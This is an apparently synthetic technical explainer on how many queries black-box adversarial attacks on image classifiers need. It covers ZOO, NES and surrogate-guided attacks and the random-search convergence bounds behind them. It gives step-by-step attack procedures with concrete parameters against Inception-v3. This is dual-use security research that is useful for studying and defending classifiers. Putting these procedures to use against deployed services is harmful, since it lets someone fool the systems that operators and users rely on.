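# How many queries black-box adversarial attacks need, and how much borrowed gradients save

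## Black-box attacks and how their cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which might stop labelling a photograph "panda" after pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the model and can only send it inputs and read the answers, as any customer of an online service can. Each input and its answer count as one query. Queries cost money, services limit their number, and a long run of near-identical images looks suspicious, so researchers judge an attack mainly by how many queries it needs. In the mathematical guarantees for the simplest attacks, that number is proportional to the number of values in the input, which for a photograph means hundreds of thousands, but in experiments a few hundred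 queries are often enough.

### The budget and the goal

Inception-v3, for example, is a classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so its input dimension, d, is 268,203. Here, every value is scaled to between 0 and 1, x is the original image, y is its correct label and x′ is the altered image.

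The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that still counts as an attack: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a norm, a measure of the change's size. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, allowed 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 budget lets 25 values go all the way from 0 to 1, or all 268,203 move by about two and a half steps. An attack that used the whole ℓ∞ budget on every value would have an ℓ2 size of about 26, roughly five times the ℓ2 budget, so a result under one norm does not carry over to the other.

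A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label and takes more queries than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) ran a plain random-direction attack against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The attack succeeded on every image in both settings, with a mean of 1,173 queries when untargeted and 1,795 when targeted.

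### Following the gradient

An attacker who holds the model's parameters, a white-box attacker, has an efficient way to find x′. The tool is the loss L(x, y), a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high score and rises as that score falls. From the parameters the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 268,203 slopes, one per value, which together point in the direction of steepest increase. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats one update:

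xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sₜ )

Here η is the step size and sₜ is the direction of the step. Under ℓ2, sₜ is the gradient divided by its length, and under ℓ∞ it is only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1 (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point within the budget. Although the method's name includes "descent", an untargeted attacker uses it to increase the loss. A few steps are often enough.

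An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient directly. If the attacker can read the model's scores, they can calculate the loss of any image by sending it to the model, but each query gives the loss at only one point and doesn't show which changes to the image would increase it.

### What the attacker can see

The number of queries an attack needs also depends on what the service returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores or the loss. Many such attacks track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The margin is useful because it changes long before the label does. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the margin drops below zero.

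In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the top class. Most small changes to an image leave that class the same, so these attacks usually start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and hard-label attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that hard-label attacks often need tens of thousands.

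Commercial services tend to fall in between, returning scores for only the top few classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for this setting. They adapted a strong score-based attack to create another, gave it the top class's score, and allowed 100,000 queries per image. A hard-label attack that ignored the score mostly outperformed it, so extra information in the answer reduces the number of queries needed only if someone has worked out how to use it.

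Attackers can also learn from a model other than the target. In a pure transfer attack, they craft the image on a surrogate model they have full access to and send the target nothing until the image is finished. This works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Ma and colleagues tested an attack that follows the surrogate's gradient without correction and queries the target only to check for success. Against one classifier for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it fooled the target on 25.6% of images in untargeted attacks and 4.3% in targeted ones.

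Hybrid attacks, as Suya and colleagues call them, combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. Some use the queries to make the surrogate a better copy of the target. Others use the surrogate's gradient to choose which queries to send, and here a borrowed gradient can replace queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 score-based attacks under the same conditions, and those that used a surrogate did best. The counts include only queries to the target, not the attacker's computation on the surrogate or the effort of obtaining one.

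### Getting slopes back by subtraction

A score-based attacker can recover a slope with a finite difference. Choose a direction v, move the image a small distance δ along it, and compare:

slope along v ≈ [ L(x + δv, y) − L(x, y) ] / δ

The attacker already knows L(x, y) from a query on the current image, so each new direction needs only one extra query. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that the estimate improves as δ shrinks, until the difference becomes too small to distinguish from noise. For example, if a service rounded its scores to two decimals, a tiny δ would give the same score twice, and the attacker would estimate a slope of zero.

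To get the whole gradient this way, the attacker uses each colour value of each pixel as a direction in turn. For Inception-v3, that takes 268,203 queries plus one on the unaltered image, or 268,204, the figure Ilyas and colleagues give. Stepping both forwards and backwards along each direction takes about twice as many. Either method gives the gradient at only one point, so ten PGD steps would take about 2.7 million queries with forward steps alone.

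An attack can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images with a single ℓ∞ step of size 0.05. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs to their true values and chose the rest at random. About half of the random signs would be right by chance, so only about 60% of all signs were correct, yet more than 60% of the images fooled the classifier.

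### The cosine as a measure of quality

The quality of a gradient estimate depends on how closely its direction matches the true gradient's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for one at right angles to the true gradient, and negative for one that points downhill. The estimate's length doesn't matter because PGD rescales it.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the true gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A step of 0.1 along the gradient raises the loss by about 0.5. An attacker who has tested only the first coordinate knows that the slope along (1, 0) is 3, and a step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about 0.3. The cosine between (1, 0) and the true gradient is 3/5 = 0.6, which equals the share of the best possible gain that the step achieves. If the attacker had tested the second coordinate instead, the cosine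 would have been 0.8.

Theorists mostly work with the squared cosine, C. In the example, the two values are 0.36 and 0.64, which sum to 1. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and a full set of d perpendicular directions also sum to 1. A random direction therefore has a squared cosine of 1/d on average, and the total for q random directions is about q/d. For Inception-v3, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002.

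A large difference in cosine clearly affects the number of queries an attack needs, but a small difference may not. Ma and colleagues provide partial evidence for this with their attack, SWITCH, which steps along a surrogate's gradient, queries the target to see whether the loss rose, and tries the opposite direction if it did not. They ran it against one CIFAR-10 classifier with eight different surrogates, and once with random vectors in place of a surrogate's gradient. The random vectors had a mean cosine of 0.026 with the true gradient and needed 751 queries on average. The surrogates had cosines between 0.108 and 0.235 and needed between 47 and 148 queries on average. Among the surrogates, a higher cosine did not always mean fewer queries. The one that needed the fewest had a cosine of 0.184, while another with a cosine of 0.221 needed 116.

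### How papers report the count

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) judges an attack by three criteria: how often it succeeds, how many queries it takes, and how large the perturbation is. Researchers limit the perturbation's size with a perturbation budget. To measure the other two, they also set a query budget, the number of queries after which they give up on an image and record a failure. Recent papers such as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) include the query budget in the definition of the attack. Researchers disagree about how large it should be. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image, but Li and colleagues thought that unrealistic and allowed 2,000. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if both budgets match, as *Back in Black* (2021) argues. Even then, papers can report different results for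 the same attack.

Papers usually report the mean or median number of queries over successful attacks only, which is how Zheng and colleagues define both. This leaves out the failures, which are the images that need the most queries. The invented figures below are for two attacks on the same ten images with a query budget of 10,000.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy images | 200 queries each | 300 queries each |
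| Three medium images | 1,000 each | 1,500 each |
| Two hard images | 6,000 each | failure |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
| Mean over successes | 1,600 | 750 |
| Median over successes | 600 | 300 |
| Mean over all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |

Attack B is worse on every image, yet its mean over successes is less than half of A's, and its median is exactly half. A smaller query budget has a similar effect. With a budget of 2,000 queries, attack A fails on the two hard images, and its mean over successes falls from 1,600 to 500 even though the attack is unchanged.

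Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make a less reliable attack look more efficient. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Ma and colleagues report a mean of 152 queries for always following the surrogate's gradient (39.8% success), 490 for SWITCH (90%), and 555 for a version of SWITCH that falls back on random directions when the surrogate doesn't help (100%). If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the means become roughly 6,100, 1,400 and 555, which reverses the order.

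Li and colleagues report both the mean over successes and the mean over all images, warning that the former "gives a false sense" when an attack often fails. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, an earlier attack averaged 409 queries over successes and their own averaged 427. Over all images, the earlier attack averaged 648 queries and theirs 481, because the earlier attack failed on 15.1% of images and theirs on 3.4%. The mean over all images also has a weakness, because it depends on how many queries are counted for each failure. With a larger query budget, the same failures would raise the mean more. Li and colleagues therefore also plot the success rate against the number of queries, so readers can choose any budget up to 2,000.

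Another remedy is to compare two attacks on the same images. Ilyas and colleagues compared an older attack, which averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of images, with a newer one, which averaged 1,781 and failed on 11.6%. Although the newer attack's overall mean was slightly higher, it averaged 1,214 queries on the images the older attack had solved.

The choice between mean and median also matters, even when every attack succeeds. The version of SWITCH with the random fallback succeeded on every image against another of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a median of 27 queries and a mean of 516, because a minority of images took thousands. The median is the better guide for an attacker who needs one wrong answer and can choose the image. The mean is the better guide for one who has to get through a thousand particular images, which would take about 516,000 queries.

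## The random-search bound: why guaranteed cost grows with dimension

Hooke and Jeeves (1961) and Nelder and Mead (1965) published direct-search methods, which minimise a function without using its gradient. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, these methods came with no bound relating the number of steps to the number of variables, d. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011; journal version, Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) supplied such a bound for random search. Its main result is that random search usually needs at most about d times as many steps as the gradient method it replaces.

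### The method and its assumptions

This section follows the optimisation literature in minimising a function f. For an attacker, f could be the margin, or the loss with its sign reversed. L, which stood for the loss in the previous section, now stands for a smoothness constant, as is usual in this literature.

Each step of random gradient-free estimation (RGF) starts with a vector u of d independent random numbers from the normal distribution. With a small distance μ and a step size h, the update is:

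g = u · [ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ

x_next = x − h · g

The fraction is the finite difference along u. The step follows u if f falls in that direction and goes the opposite way if f rises.

On average g is very close to the true gradient, because the sideways parts of u cancel over many draws. But a single g is a poor estimate, and its squared length averages about d times that of the gradient. Full-length steps would overshoot, so Nesterov shrinks the step size h by a factor of about d, from gradient descent's 1/L to 1/(4(d + 4)L). This is how the dimension enters the number of queries. The probes must also get shorter as d grows. Bringing f within ε of its minimum calls for an average probe length of about √(ε/(dL)), so rounded scores do more harm in higher dimensions.

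The bound depends on assumptions about f. In the formulas below, ∇f(x) is the gradient of f at x, and a dot between two vectors means their inner product.

Smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. It follows that f never rises far above its tangent plane:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Convexity means that f never dips below its tangent plane, so f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x). A convex function has no false valleys, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Strong convexity adds a minimum amount of upward curvature τ in every direction:

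f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (τ/2)‖y − x‖²

The condition number, L/τ, is the ratio of the largest curvature the assumptions allow to the smallest. It is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

### From one step to the whole bound

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, derive the result in a form that uses the squared cosine C directly. Suppose the attacker has chosen a direction v of length 1. By smoothness, moving a distance η against v gives

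f(x − ηv) ≤ f(x) − η ∇f(x)·v + (L/2)η²

The right-hand side is smallest when η = ∇f(x)·v / L. With that step,

f(x) − f(x_next) ≥ (∇f(x)·v)² / 2L = C ‖∇f(x)‖² / 2L

The last equality holds because ∇f(x)·v is the gradient's length times the cosine between the gradient and v. A true gradient step has C = 1, so C is the fraction of a true step's guaranteed progress that the attacker gets.

Suppose the attacker measures the slope along each of q random, mutually perpendicular directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. The sum is the projection of the gradient onto the space spanned by the q directions. Cheng and colleagues prove that no other combination of the same q measurements has a larger C. Its C is the sum of the q individual squared cosines, so the expected C is q/d.

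Convexity turns this one-step result into a result about the minimum. Let x* be the minimiser, δₜ = f(xₜ) − f(x*) the gap after t steps, and R the greatest distance from x* to any point where f is no higher than at the start. Convexity gives δₜ ≤ ∇f(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) ≤ R‖∇f(xₜ)‖, so the gradient cannot be small while the gap is large. Putting this into the one-step decrease gives, for the expected gap,

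δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ − (q/d) · δₜ² / 2LR²

Dividing both sides by δₜδₜ₊₁ shows that 1/δ grows by at least (q/d)/2LR² per step. Smoothness also limits the starting gap to LR²/2, so 1/δ starts at least one such increment above zero. After T steps, therefore,

expected gap ≤ 2LR² · (d/q) / (T + 1)

With true gradients, the same argument gives the same formula without d/q.

To bring the gap down to ε, the attacker needs about 2LR²d/(qε) steps. Each step measures q slopes, so the total is about 2LR²d/ε slopes. q cancels because measuring more directions per step reduces the number of steps proportionally. Each step also needs one query at the new starting point, which doubles the total number of queries when q = 1 and adds 5% when q = 20.

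For Inception-v3, with d = 268,203, an attacker who uses 50 directions per step has an average C of about 0.00019. The attacker needs 5,364 such steps, or 268,200 slope queries, to accumulate the guaranteed progress of one true gradient step. Matching the guaranteed progress of ten true gradient steps takes about 2.7 million queries, as many as measuring every coordinate slope before each step. Random search therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for the same guarantee, and only lets the attacker take a first step after 50 slope queries instead of 268,203.

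For the function f(x) = (L/2)‖x‖², one true gradient step of the right length reaches the minimum. A step along a random direction removes, on average, 1/d of the remaining gap between f and its minimum value. After d such steps, 37% of the gap is left because independent random directions partly overlap. Reducing the gap to 1% takes about 4.6d steps, or 1.2 million for Inception-v3.

### Strong convexity and acceleration

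If f is strongly convex, the gradient is at least large enough that ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2τδ. The one-step decrease then removes a fixed fraction of the gap, τC/L, and the expected gap after T steps is at most

δ₀ · exp( −(τ/L)(q/d)T )

The number of queries needed is now proportional to d(L/τ) · ln(δ₀/ε). Halving ε adds a constant number of queries instead of doubling the total, but the total still grows in proportion to d.

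Nesterov also analysed an accelerated version, which keeps two sequences of points. One moves in ordinary short steps, and the other in longer steps that accumulate all past gradient estimates. The method estimates each new gradient at a point between the two. With true gradients, acceleration reduces the number of steps from order LR²/ε to order √(LR²/ε).

With random directions, the accumulating sequence needs an estimate that equals the gradient on average. The projection onto q directions is too short for that, so the method must multiply it by d/q, which also magnifies its error. In the version by Cheng and colleagues, the step size of the accumulating sequence depends on the expected C divided by L times the average squared length of the scaled-up estimate relative to the gradient's. The expected C is q/d and the relative squared length is d/q, so the ratio is q²/(Ld²), and the gap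 shrinks in proportion to d²/(q²T²). Solving for T and multiplying by q gives a query total proportional to d/√ε, where q again cancels but d remains.

The table leaves out constant factors.

| Function and method | Steps with true gradients | Queries with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, plain | LR²/ε | d · LR²/ε |
| Convex, accelerated | √(LR²/ε) | d · √(LR²/ε) |
| Strongly convex, plain | (L/τ) · ln(1/ε) | d · (L/τ) · ln(1/ε) |
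| Strongly convex, accelerated | √(L/τ) · ln(1/ε) | d · √(L/τ) · ln(1/ε) |

If LR²/ε is 10,000, for example, acceleration reduces the count for Inception-v3 from about 2.7 billion to about 27 million, which is still a hundred times d.

The proof predicted the results well when Nesterov tested it on a smooth convex function that theorists use as a worst case for gradient methods. To reach a relative accuracy of 0.000015, gradient descent took 7,654 steps. Random search took an average of 31,055 blocks of d steps over 20 runs, with little variation between runs. The accelerated versions took 233 steps and 953 blocks, respectively. With or without acceleration, random search needed about 4d times as many steps as gradient descent, and Nesterov suggests that the 4 comes from his cautious step size.

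### No method avoids the factor on every function

These guarantees show what one method can achieve, and a better method might need fewer queries. A lower bound limits the possible improvement because, for any method, some function in the class requires at least the stated number of queries.

The round bowl again shows why such bounds exist. If its centre is an unknown point c, then f(x) = (L/2)‖x − c‖², and comparing the values at two points gives one linear equation for the d coordinates of c. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere on a sphere around the starting point, then after m equations the best guess leaves an expected fraction 1 − m/d of the original gap. Halving the expected gap therefore takes d/2 comparisons, however the attacker chooses the points.

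*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves a lower bound for noisy answers. The function f is an average over random data, and each answer reflects one random sample. The algorithm may query two points on the same sample, so part of the noise cancels in the difference. The functions used in the proof are linear, with gradients of root-mean-square length at most G, inside a ball of radius R. After k ≥ d pairs of queries, the expected error of any algorithm on the worst such function is at least GR√d/(24√k). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of dG²R²/ε² pairs, compared with on the order of G²R²/ε² samples for an algorithm that sees full noisy gradients. Querying more than two points per sample reduces the number of samples but not the total number of queries.

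Without pairing, each query uses its own sample and the noise no longer cancels. Duchi and colleagues show that the number of queries required then rises to order d²/ε². Their result covers convex functions whose values change at a limited rate, with G, R and the noise variance all set to 1.

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) also assumed fresh noise on each query, with mean zero and variance σ², but restricted f to smooth, strongly convex functions. Even for these functions, the error after a large number T of queries is at least a constant times √(dσ²/T), so reaching error ε takes at least on the order of dσ²/ε² queries. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) showed that the attainable error for these functions is of order √(d²/T), which raises the requirement to the order of d²/ε² queries.

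Jamieson and colleagues also considered weaker queries that reveal only which of two points has the lower value. If each comparison is correct with a fixed probability above one half, the number of queries needed is at least proportional to d · ln(1/ε).

An ordinary classifier, however, returns the same scores each time it receives the same image, so an attacker usually faces no noise at all. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, a new preprint, treat exact answers. They consider smooth convex functions with a minimiser within distance R of the origin, and algorithms that may use randomness and adapt each query to earlier answers. To get within ε ≤ LR²/32 of the minimum with probability at least 2/3 on every such function, an algorithm needs at least

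max { 5d/16, (d/4096) · min( d, √(LR²/ε) ) }

queries. For Inception-v3 the first term is 83,814. That is the price of reducing the gap to a sixteenth of the largest value it can have at the origin. The second term grows with d and ε in the same way as the accelerated method's cost until ε falls below LR²/d², so no algorithm can improve on that growth for the whole class. Its constant is small, though, and it overtakes the first term only when LR²/ε exceeds about 1.6 million.

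### Effective dimension

Lower bounds apply to a class of functions as a whole, and a particular function may be much easier. The derivation above uses a smoothness inequality that assumes the largest possible curvature, L, in every direction. If f is steeply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest, it curves little along a typical random direction, and the attacker can take a much longer step.

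Suppose f is quadratic. Its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, is then constant and gives the curvature along any direction. The trace of H, written tr(H), is the sum of its d principal curvatures. Take one RGF step with a normal vector u and a vanishingly small μ, so that x_next = x − h(∇f(x)·u)u. The exact change in f is

f(x_next) − f(x) = −h(∇f(x)·u)² + (h²/2)(∇f(x)·u)² · uᵀHu

Averaged over u, (∇f(x)·u)² is ‖∇f(x)‖². Its product with uᵀHu averages ‖∇f(x)‖² tr(H) + 2∇f(x)ᵀH∇f(x), which is at most ‖∇f(x)‖² (tr(H) + 2L). The best step size for this bound is h = 1/(tr(H) + 2L), and with it

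expected decrease ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖² / 2L(r + 2), where r = tr(H)/L

A true gradient step guarantees that f decreases by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/2L. Matching that decrease takes about r + 2 random directions instead of d, where r is an effective dimension. If all the curvatures equal L, r equals d and there is no saving.

Suppose that 100 of the 268,203 directions have curvature L and the others have curvature L/10,000. Then r is about 127, and one gradient step's worth of progress takes about 129 directions, a reduction of more than 2,000-fold. If the others have curvature L/100, r is about 2,781, because so many small curvatures add up.

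To get this saving, an attacker must take steps about d/(r + 2) times longer than those in the standard bound, and choosing that length requires an estimate of tr(H). *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) shows that the gradient queries can provide this estimate with little extra work. The attacker queries both x + μu and x − μu. The difference between the two values gives the slope along u. The sum of the two values, minus 2f(x), is about μ²uᵀHu, and uᵀHu equals tr(H) on average.

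For functions that are not quadratic, the Hessian changes from point to point. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) defines the effective dimension as

ED_α = the largest value, over all x, of Σ σᵢ(∇²f(x))^α

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the Hessian and α is a positive exponent. For a convex function and α = 1, this is the largest trace anywhere. Smaller exponents give more weight to small curvatures. The paper develops a theory in which the number of queries depends only weakly on d when the effective dimension is small. The condition is demanding, since the curvature must stay concentrated at every point and not only near the starting image. To apply the theory to an image classifier, a researcher would have to measure the curvature of its loss with respect to the image's pixels along the path of an attack.

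This result is compatible with the lower bound of Dorn and colleagues because their class includes functions with r close to d. Strong convexity also limits the saving. If every direction has curvature at least τ, the trace is at least dτ, so r is at least dτ/L. For a strongly convex quadratic, the number of queries needed to reduce the gap by a constant factor falls from order d(L/τ) to order (r + 2)(L/τ), which is still larger than d. In the example with curvatures L and L/10,000, the figure falls from about 2.7 billion to about 1.3 million. Replacing d with r therefore removes the dependence on d only when the attacker does not need to make progress in the flat directions.

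### What an attack on a classifier changes

The loss of a neural network is not convex as a function of the image. The one-step decrease still holds, since its derivation uses only smoothness, and summing it over T steps shows that the smallest expected squared gradient norm is at most 2L(d/q)δ₀/T. Nesterov's bound for non-convex functions has the same form, with about d/ε² steps needed to bring the gradient norm down to ε. The factor d remains, but the guarantee is weaker, because a point with a small gradient may be a local minimum where the classifier is still right.

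Smoothness often fails too, because many networks use units whose output has a kink. The slope jumps there, so no finite L bounds how fast it changes. If f is convex and its values change at a rate of at most L₀, Nesterov's guarantee for the finite-difference method becomes 4(d + 4)²L₀²R²/ε² steps, which grows roughly as d². Duchi and colleagues reduced this to order d · ln(d)/ε² by adding a second random displacement before measuring the slope, which makes the measurement unlikely to straddle a kink.

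How much of that cost is unavoidable depends on the required accuracy. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) studied deterministic algorithms that receive exact answers to their queries, on a ball of radius 1 with L₀ = 1. To reach an accuracy of order 1/√d, these algorithms need at least on the order of d²/ln(d) queries, while algorithms that also receive gradients need on the order of d. Kerger credits the proof to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and supplies a version verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

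On functions with kinks, the number of steps a method takes does not always follow the proven bounds. Nesterov compared the finite-difference method, whose bound grows with d², with a version that uses exact slopes, whose bound grows with d. On a test function with 256 variables, at a relative accuracy of 0.002, the finite-difference version took 656 blocks of 256 steps, while the exact-slope version took 14,773 blocks. Nesterov could not explain the difference.

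Even where L exists, it is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes anywhere, while an attack explores only a small region around one image. If the gradient changes more slowly in that region, the bound overstates the number of queries needed, and a step size of 1/L is smaller than necessary.

The bound for smooth functions does not account for the perturbation budget. Projecting a step back into the budget may undo part of its progress, but it does not in general invalidate the guarantee, because Nesterov's analysis of convex functions with kinks allows for projection. The derivation above does not cover the usual ℓ∞ attack, which keeps only the signs of the estimate.

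The constraint helps the attacker in one respect, by limiting how far away the best allowed image can be. The plain bound grows with R², so it is about 27 times larger under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 than under the ℓ2 budget of 5, because the ℓ∞ budget allows a greater ℓ2 distance. A budget on the sum of absolute changes would help more, by lowering the dimension factor. For smooth convex functions with a minimiser in such a region, the results that Dorn and colleagues collect and match put this factor at about √d, apart from logarithms, or 518 for Inception-v3. The common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets do not give this reduction.

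The stopping rule probably matters most. The bound counts queries until f is within ε of its minimum, but an attacker stops as soon as the label changes. Suppose the margin is close to linear within an ℓ2 budget B, and a white-box attacker would need to move only a fraction ρ of B along the true gradient to bring the margin to zero. An attacker who uses the whole budget then needs a direction with a cosine of only ρ. Since C is about q/d for q random directions, the requirement becomes

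q ≈ ρ²d

If a white-box attack needs the whole budget, the estimate is again d queries. If it needs a tenth of the budget, 2,682 queries are enough for Inception-v3, and if it needs a fiftieth, 107 are enough. The number of queries is still proportional to d, but the multiplier can be small enough to bring it down to the thousands that measured attacks on ImageNet take. This is a rough estimate for a nearly linear margin, though a researcher could check it for each image by measuring ρ with a white-box attack.

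Cheng and colleagues ran plain and accelerated random search as targeted attacks on 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. With 20 directions per step, plain search needed a median of 777 queries, about as many as the bound gives for one true gradient step, and accelerated search needed 735. Halving the step size raised the medians to 1,596 for plain search and 1,386 for accelerated search. Acceleration had helped much more on mathematical test functions with large condition numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attacks succeed in too few steps for acceleration to make much difference, and they add that it has no proven advantage when the function is not convex.

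## NES and Bandits: thousands of queries instead of hundreds of thousands

In 2017 and 2018, researchers attacked Inception-v3 with three methods that estimate gradients from queries. ZOO measured slopes one colour value at a time and used hundreds of thousands of queries per image. NES measured slopes along random directions and used thousands. Bandits also used two properties that most image gradients share, which reduced the mean to about 1,100 queries.

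### ZOO: one colour value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner so that it could run on queries alone. The name is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation from function values without gradients. ZOO has no fixed perturbation budget. It looks for a small perturbation by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

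where the norm is ℓ2, c is a weight, and f is a margin that stops at zero once the label changes. Chen and colleagues compute the margin from the logarithms of the class probabilities, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

ZOO measures each slope by stepping both forwards and backwards, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. The attack never computes a full gradient. It repeats these steps instead:

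1. Pick 128 colour values at random.
2. For each value, query the image with that value raised by 0.0001 and again with it lowered by 0.0001. The difference in the objective, divided by 0.0002, is the slope.
3. Change each of the 128 values using Adam, an update rule that sets each value's step from running averages of its past slopes.

Even with this shortcut, 268,203 values are too many to work through. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarged it to 299 × 299 by interpolation before adding it to the photograph. They tested this on 150 ImageNet images with a limit of 1,500 rounds per image. That limit allows 192,000 slope measurements, or about 62 for each of the 3,072 values, and takes 384,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of images, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 1.20. The white-box attack succeeded on all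 of them, with a mean of 0.37.

A small search space can also leave out every perturbation that works. ZOO found no successful untargeted attack on a photograph of a bagel when it searched only 32 × 32 perturbations. Chen and colleagues also tried to make the classifier label the bagel "grand piano". They began with a 32 × 32 perturbation, refined it to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, and sampled more often from regions where the perturbation was already large. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It took 17,403 rounds without this uneven sampling, and it did not succeed within the 20,000-round limit without the gradual refinement.

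### NES: random directions in pairs

Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general method for optimising a function from its values. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used it to attack image classifiers. The method replaces the loss at the image x with the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies, x + σu, where u is a vector of independent normal random numbers and σ is small. The gradient of this average is

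∇E[ L(x + σu) ] = E[ L(x + σu) · u ] / σ

where E means the average over u. The right-hand side contains only loss values, so an attacker can estimate it by querying a sample of noisy copies and averaging the results.

NES draws its noise in pairs, u and −u. Each pair then contributes

u · [ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] / 2σ

which is the slope along u multiplied by u. NES is therefore the random gradient-free estimation of the previous section with a two-sided difference, and the same dimension bound applies to it.

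Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks as follows:

1. Draw 25 random vectors u and query x + 0.001u and x − 0.001u for each, 50 queries in all.
2. Multiply each vector by its measured slope for the target class's probability, and average the results.
3. Move every colour value by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of this estimate, and project the image back into an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.
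4. Repeat until the classifier gives the target label.

They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class and a limit of a million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. Each step estimated the gradient from 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, so the estimate typically had a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The 2017 version of the work reported the same success rate and a mean of 24,780 queries.

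Ilyas and colleagues say NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. They did not run the two attacks side by side, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 size of the perturbation over a fixed number of rounds, while NES stops at the first success within an ℓ∞ budget. *AutoZOOM* (2018) does directly compare ZOO with another random-direction attack. This attack, also called AutoZOOM, searches a smaller space and maps the results to full-sized perturbations with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. On ImageNet, it reached its first success with 99.39% fewer queries than ZOO, a saving of more than 2.2 million. That leaves roughly 13,500 queries, about as many as NES needed.

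In the NES results, the number of queries grew much more slowly than the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the targeted attack took a mean of 4,910 queries. Images for Inception-v3 have 87 times as many values, but the attack took only five times as many queries on average.

### Why a rough direction is enough

A linear model helps to explain these numbers. It is the rough estimate from the end of the previous section, an illustration that does not come from the papers on the attacks. Suppose that the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one is flat near the image, at a distance r along the true gradient, and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of e. The share ρ of the budget that a white-box attacker needs is then r/e, and the estimate of ρ²d random directions becomes

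q ≈ d(r/e)²

With r/e = 0.1, this gives about 2,700 directions for Inception-v3. NES uses two queries per direction, so it needs about 5,400 queries. Spreading the directions over several steps does not change the total if the attacker ends up using the whole budget, because the sum of several independent estimates is as good as one estimate made from all the directions at once.

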